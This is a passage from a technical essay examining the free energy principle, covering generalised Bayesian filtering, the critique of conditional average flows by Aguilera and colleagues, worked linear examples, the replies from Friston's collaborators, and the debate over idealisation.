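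The argument uses generalised coordinates, x⃗ = (x, x′, x″, …). Over a short interval these values determine the path, so one point in the enlarged space represents a whole path. Friston and colleagues assume smooth Gaussian noise and approximate the flow by a linear function. The points then have a Gaussian density, and its negative logarithm, ℒ, measures how improbable each path is. The most likely path minimises ℒ, and one can find it by solving

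dx⃗/dt = Dx⃗ − ∇ℒ(x⃗).

The operator D replaces each entry with the next derivative, so the first term predicts where the path is going and the second corrects the prediction. Because internal and external paths are independent given the blanket path, the internal part separates from the rest. Setting ℒ equal to the free energy gives

dμ⃗/dt = Dμ⃗ − ∂F/∂μ⃗.

Without active states, this is the equation of a generalised Bayesian filter, a class of filters that includes an extended form of the Kalman filter used in navigation.

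The link depends on several assumptions that the rest of the derivation does not make:

- **Smooth noise.** Elsewhere the theory uses white noise, whose derivatives have infinite variance, so the list of derivatives has no meaning for it.
- **Short times or linear flow.** The linear approximation is exact for linear systems, but for nonlinear ones it is accurate only briefly.
- **Restrictions on action.** The filter result holds without active states. To include them, Friston and colleagues need the paths of active and internal states to be independent of external paths given the sensory path. This holds for what they call precise particles, in which noise on the particle's own states is vanishingly small.

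Smooth noise may well be more realistic. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa calls white noise "not fit for purpose" for complex biological systems above the molecular level, because their noise usually comes from other systems and has memory. He also says a version of the theory developed specifically for such noise is less rigorous than the 2023 one.

A more basic problem is that the corrections come from a different source than a filter's. A filter corrects its estimate by comparing a model of the outside with the sensory data. In a sparsely coupled system, the equations for external and sensory states do not contain μ, so without active states, the slope of ℒ with respect to the internal path comes entirely from the internal states' own equation of motion. This slope and the filter's correction can both be zero on the most likely path, if that path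 encodes the right belief, but they need not agree anywhere else. Friston and colleagues ensure that the path encodes the right belief by again setting q equal to the true conditional density, now with the internal path as its mean.

A simple case shows what this leaves out. Let an internal state follow its sensory input according to

dμ/dt = −kμ + s.

The internal state μ averages recent input, and k sets how quickly it discounts older input. A Kalman filter does the same, but its rate depends on how fast the outside changes and how noisy the sensor is. Sparse coupling permits any positive k, so k need not match the filter's rate. One can still find a conversion that turns the path of μ and its derivatives into the right belief, but then the conversion performs the filtering.

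The link is much stronger for systems that researchers design. To simulate an agent, Friston and colleagues write down a model of how external and sensory states behave, choose a form for the belief, and make the internal states follow the resulting free energy gradient. Since the exact belief is usually too hard to compute, they return to an approximate q, and the divergence is again greater than zero. Internal states in such a simulation do perform approximate inference, because the researchers gave them the equations of a filter.

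## Whether the free energy gradient describes how a system behaves

If free energy is to describe how a cell's states change, the description has to follow from the cell's own motion, because nobody gives a cell the equations of a filter. Later derivations of the principle are meant to obtain this description from the conditional average flow, which is a variable's mean rate of change for a given blanket state. They equate this average with a free energy gradient and then treat the gradient as a description of behaviour. Aguilera and colleagues mainly object that the average rate of change differs from the rate of change of an average.

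### Two rates of change

When the mercury in a thermometer is at 20 °C, the expected external state for that blanket state is the room's average temperature over all moments with the mercury at 20 °C. The conditional average flow is the room's average rate of warming over the same moments. As the mercury in one thermometer warms during an afternoon, the expected room temperature also rises, because each mercury temperature has its own expected room temperature. How fast it rises depends on how fast the mercury is warming, and this need not match the room's average rate of warming.

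Write η̄(b) for the expected external state when the blanket is in state b. The assumption that would connect the two rates is

dη̄(b)/dt ≈ average of f_η given b.

Aguilera and colleagues call this Assumption 3*. They note that the literature usually doesn't state it, but Parr and colleagues and Friston's 2019 monograph use one symbol for both quantities, and a later step in the derivation depends on the assumption. That step uses the synchronisation map σ to carry the result from external to internal states. The map connects expected states, and therefore their rates of change, but not conditional average flows. Those need a different map, which Aguilera and colleagues derive for linear systems.

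A looser reading, Assumption 3**, does not require the equality. It lets one interpret the system as descending a free energy gradient on average if the conditional average flow points down that gradient. Friston, Da Costa and Parr took this position in their 2021 reply. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to the statement that a population's actions maximise evolutionary fitness on average, which could be true and still reveal little about what one organism will do next.

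Their weak-coupling expansion shows how far the strict reading is from correct. With means of zero and equal noise on all variables, the leading terms are

dη̄(b)/dt ≈ −½(C_bηᵀ + C_ηb)(b − ω_b)
average of f_η given b ≈ −½(C_bηᵀ − C_ηb) b

where C_ηb is the influence of the blanket on the external states, C_bη is the reverse influence, and ω_b is the noise on the blanket. The average flow leaves out the noise and has the wrong sign for C_ηb. The two expressions agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them. Weaker coupling does not help, because both expressions shrink in proportion to it.

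Aguilera and colleagues also simulated the difference, using two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable with random couplings of +0.1 or −0.1. They compared the expected external state, computed from the actual blanket state at each moment, with a second quantity that changed at the rate given by the conditional average flow. In the first simulation, the noise had amplitude 0.1 and the groups formed the symmetric chain η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ. The second quantity followed a random walk that the expected state did not. In the second simulation, they chose the most favourable conditions, with noise of only 0.001 and a one-way loop without the agent's influence on its surroundings, but the two quantities still drifted apart.

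The second quantity drifts because the conditional average flow depends only on the present blanket state. It has no tendency to return after it deviates, so small errors accumulate. This counts against the strict reading, but defenders of the looser reading never claimed that the two curves would match.

### An average flow that points the wrong way

Against the looser reading, Aguilera and colleagues offer a system with one external and one blanket variable:

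dη/dt = −η + 1.2b + ω₁
db/dt = −η − b + ω₂

Each noise term has unit strength (Γ = 1). Solving for the steady state gives a variance of 1.0545 for η and 0.9545 for b, with a covariance of 0.0455. The article prints the two variances in swapped order, and its formula for the average flow in terms of the expected state also has an error. The system spirals towards zero after every disturbance.

The expected external state is 0.0455/0.9545 times b, or about 0.048b. Over all moments when b is 1, the average rate of change of η is −0.048 + 1.2, or about 1.15. That is 24.2 times the expected external state and has the same sign, so the average flow points away from zero. But b changes on average at −0.048 − 1, and the expected external state changes at 0.048 times that rate, or about −0.05. That is −1.05 times its value, so the expected external state moves towards zero.

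The external state returns, but anyone who read the average flow as a tendency of the system would conclude that it runs away. Aguilera and colleagues explain that holding the blanket fixed cuts the external state off from its history. In the real system, a large η pushes b down, and the lower b then pulls η back. An average over separate moments with the same b leaves out this sequence. They connect this to enactive theories of cognition, which hold that an organism makes sense of its world through its history of interactions.

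However, the example is not a fair test of the whole principle. It has no internal states, so nothing in it could hold a belief. It also has a solenoidal coupling of 1.1 between the external variable and the blanket variable, which is larger than the noise strength. The strict version of the theory forbids any solenoidal coupling between groups.

### Without solenoidal coupling, the average flow is zero

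Removing the forbidden coupling does not rescue the average flow. If Q has no entries between groups, the flow of the external states is (Q − Γ) times the gradient of surprisal with respect to η. For a system with a Markov blanket, the average of that gradient is

−∫ p(η | b) ∇_η ln p(η | b) dη = −∫ ∇_η p(η | b) dη = 0,

because the density falls to zero at both extremes. The conditional average flow is therefore exactly zero for every blanket state, whether or not the density is Gaussian. The same holds for the internal states. Aguilera and colleagues remark on this for weakly coupled systems, but the result does not need weak coupling.

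The gradient pulls η down when it is above its usual value for a given blanket state and up when it is below. Averaging over all cases cancels these pulls. Friston's 2013 derivation avoided this by averaging over external states alone. The later version also averages over internal states, which removes the motion it was meant to describe.

If Q does couple the external states to the blanket, and stays constant, the same calculation gives

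average of f_η given b = Q_ηb ∂ℑ(b)/∂b.

In the two-variable example this is 1.1 × b/0.9545, or 1.15b, as before. The average flow comes entirely from solenoidal circulation, not from descent on the external states' surprisal. Since the average flow is either zero or solenoidal, it cannot support the claim that a system descends free energy on average. But the wrong-way flow that the critics describe cannot arise in systems that obey the strict version.

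### How the defenders replied

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accept that an average of flows is not the flow of an average. They trace the confusion to an "unfortunate notational choice" by Parr and colleagues, whose equation, they say, should have had an average on its left-hand side. They argue that the principle, read this way, never relied on Assumption 3*, and that the critics' results are accurate but do not undermine it.

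The correction makes the equation true but reduces it to zero equals zero. The right-hand side is a surprisal gradient evaluated at the most likely external state given the blanket. Surprisal is lowest at that state, so its gradient there is zero. The left-hand side is the conditional average flow, which is also zero under the strict version.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also object that the critics expected free energy and surprisal to have similar gradients, when the theory requires only that they share a minimum. They illustrate the difference with two flows in a plane, (−x, −y) and (y, −x). A quarter turn converts one into the other and both vanish at the origin, but the first runs straight to the origin while the second circles it forever. The point about gradients is sound, but it also limits what the principle can explain, because the location of a minimum does not determine whether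 or how a system reaches it. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel concede this, writing that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way.

Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, generally agrees with the critics about the average internal flow, and notes that the free energy gradient at the most likely internal state is "trivially" zero. Heins therefore applies the claim instead to the joint flow of internal and blanket states, at any values they might take. Heins tests this on a system with the same inverse covariance matrix as Da Costa and colleagues' three-variable example and a noise strength of 2 on each variable. For external states between −15 and 15, Heins finds the internal and blanket values at which their flow stops.

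When there is no solenoidal coupling between external and blanket states, these values lie on the line of most likely internal states, where free energy is lowest for each blanket state. They stay there however strong the solenoidal coupling between blanket and internal states is. With the blanket-internal coupling held at 1, any solenoidal coupling between external and blanket states turns the resting values away from the line. Heins concludes that the requirements are looser than the critics had said. But in this system the permitted coupling makes external states act directly on internal ones. Heins acknowledges this and notes that recent work still counts a one-way influence as sparse coupling. The four-group scheme that the critics tested rules out direct influence between internal and external states in either direction.

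Sakthivadivel's separate commentary, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), finds the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. It holds that the principle reveals little of interest about linear systems, and proposes formulating the theory using densities over paths instead of states. *On Bayesian Mechanics* likewise distinguishes applications in which paths track one another from those that concern the most likely states.

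Aguilera and his coauthors answered the commentaries in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They say that their critique addressed one technical theory among several, the "approximate Bayesian inference lemma", and that their main contribution was to show the value of testing such theories on specific models. This narrower description fits the evidence, because an objection to conditional average flows does not automatically apply to a theory of paths.

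### The path of least action

The 2023 restatement makes paths central. Friston and colleagues define the path of least action as the most likely path, which a system takes when the noise is zero, its most likely value. The rate of change along this path is the flow, f. They get this result by dropping a term from the action, which is justified for very weak noise or over short times. For active and internal states in a system of the restricted form, with constant Q, the flow is (Q − Γ) times the gradient of free energy. The path therefore follows the gradient at every moment without averaging, and the objection to Assumption 3* does not apply to it.

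But Friston and colleagues also identify this path with the succession of most likely active and internal states, one for each sensory state. A calculation not found in either side's papers shows that the two generally differ. The most likely states have the lowest surprisal given the present sensory state, so the surprisal gradient with respect to them is zero. Free energy equals surprisal under the 2023 definition of belief, so its gradient is also zero, whatever the sensory state. If the most likely states moved down this gradient, they would never move. Yet they have to move whenever the sensory state does, or they could not stand for different beliefs.

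A small system shows what happens instead. Let one sensory and one active variable influence each other equally, so that there is no solenoidal coupling:

ds/dt = −s + ½a + ω₁
da/dt = −a + ½s + ω₂

The most likely active state is s/2, and the free energy gradient with respect to a is a − s/2. Suppose that s rises steadily by 0.2 per unit of time. The most likely active state then rises by 0.1 per unit of time, even though the gradient there is zero. Without noise, the actual active state eventually rises at the same rate, but stays 0.1 below the most likely value. The gradient at the actual state is nonzero only because of this lag. An internal state that lagged in the same way would encode the belief that suited the sensory state one unit of time earlier.

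The lag shrinks as the sensory state changes more slowly, so for slow signals the path of least action stays close to the most likely states. Friston and colleagues correctly describe active and internal states as flowing towards their most likely values and staying there if sensory states change slowly, and as chasing a moving target otherwise. The free energy gradient describes how states approach their most likely values, including the spiral by which a displaced state returns, but not how those values change. The same is true of their version in generalised coordinates, where the gradient vanishes on the most likely path and the term that predicts the next position from the present velocity accounts for all the motion.

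### Exact description or idealisation

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that explaining the brain through generative models (joint probability distributions over sensations and their hidden causes) and probabilistic inference requires idealising it. Friston responds in *The Physics of ‘As If’* with the joke about a physicist whose plan for raising milk production works only for spherical cows in a vacuum. Asked whether the free energy principle contains such idealisations, he answers "yes and no".

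Friston uses the moon as an example. An astronomer can treat it as a sphere with a position and a velocity and describe its movement exactly at that scale, although landing there requires knowing about the craters. Friston holds that populations of neurons likewise perform inference exactly, at a suitable scale. By "as if" he means a mathematical equivalence that allows more than one interpretation, rather than a loose resemblance.

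In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff replies that the moon's movement can be described exactly only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball that rolls down one side of a U-shaped track climbs to the same height on the other. Real tracks have friction and balls meet air resistance, so the law holds only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff does not think this discredits the principle.

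The comparison with Galileo works for only some versions of the principle. A real ball follows the law more closely as the track gets smoother, and a real system follows its path of least action more closely as the noise gets weaker, so that path is an ordinary idealisation. The comparison fails for Assumption 3*, which does not become more accurate as coupling weakens. Friston's appeal to scale does not settle the matter for brains, because it is still an empirical question whether the activity of neuronal populations has a flow of the required form.

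### What the principle is for

Friston and colleagues say that biological theories usually explain what things must do in order to exist, while the free energy principle describes what things must do if they exist. They answer "probably no" to the question of whether the resulting description is useful in itself. They point out that the principle of least action does not teach anyone to throw a ball, but it yields the ball's trajectory given the details of a particular throw. Similarly, the free energy principle is meant to yield an agent's behavior once a researcher has specified a generative model.

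On this view, a failed prediction counts against the generative model, not the principle. That is a reasonable way to treat a mathematical framework, but a mathematical statement that experiments can't test can still be refuted by counterexamples, which is what the critics produced. The analogy with mechanics also has a gap. Given the forces on a ball, the principle of least action yields the ball's actual equation of motion. A generative model yields the behaviour of an agent that minimises free energy, and the derivation was supposed to establish whether a particular organism is such an agent.

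The critique does not apply to models that assume the answer to that question, because they do not claim that such an agent emerges from a random process with the right boundary. Biehl and colleagues make this point, and leave open whether the faults they found can be repaired. A researcher can therefore build an active inference model of a person's choices, compare it with rival models on the same data, and keep it if it predicts better, whether or not the derivation can be repaired.

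The idea that every persisting thing must minimise free energy can no longer support such a model. Aguilera and colleagues think this matters in practice. They write that theories such as predictive coding, which treats the brain as constantly correcting its predictions of sensory input, get much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the principle's mathematical core, though they do not entirely depend on it.
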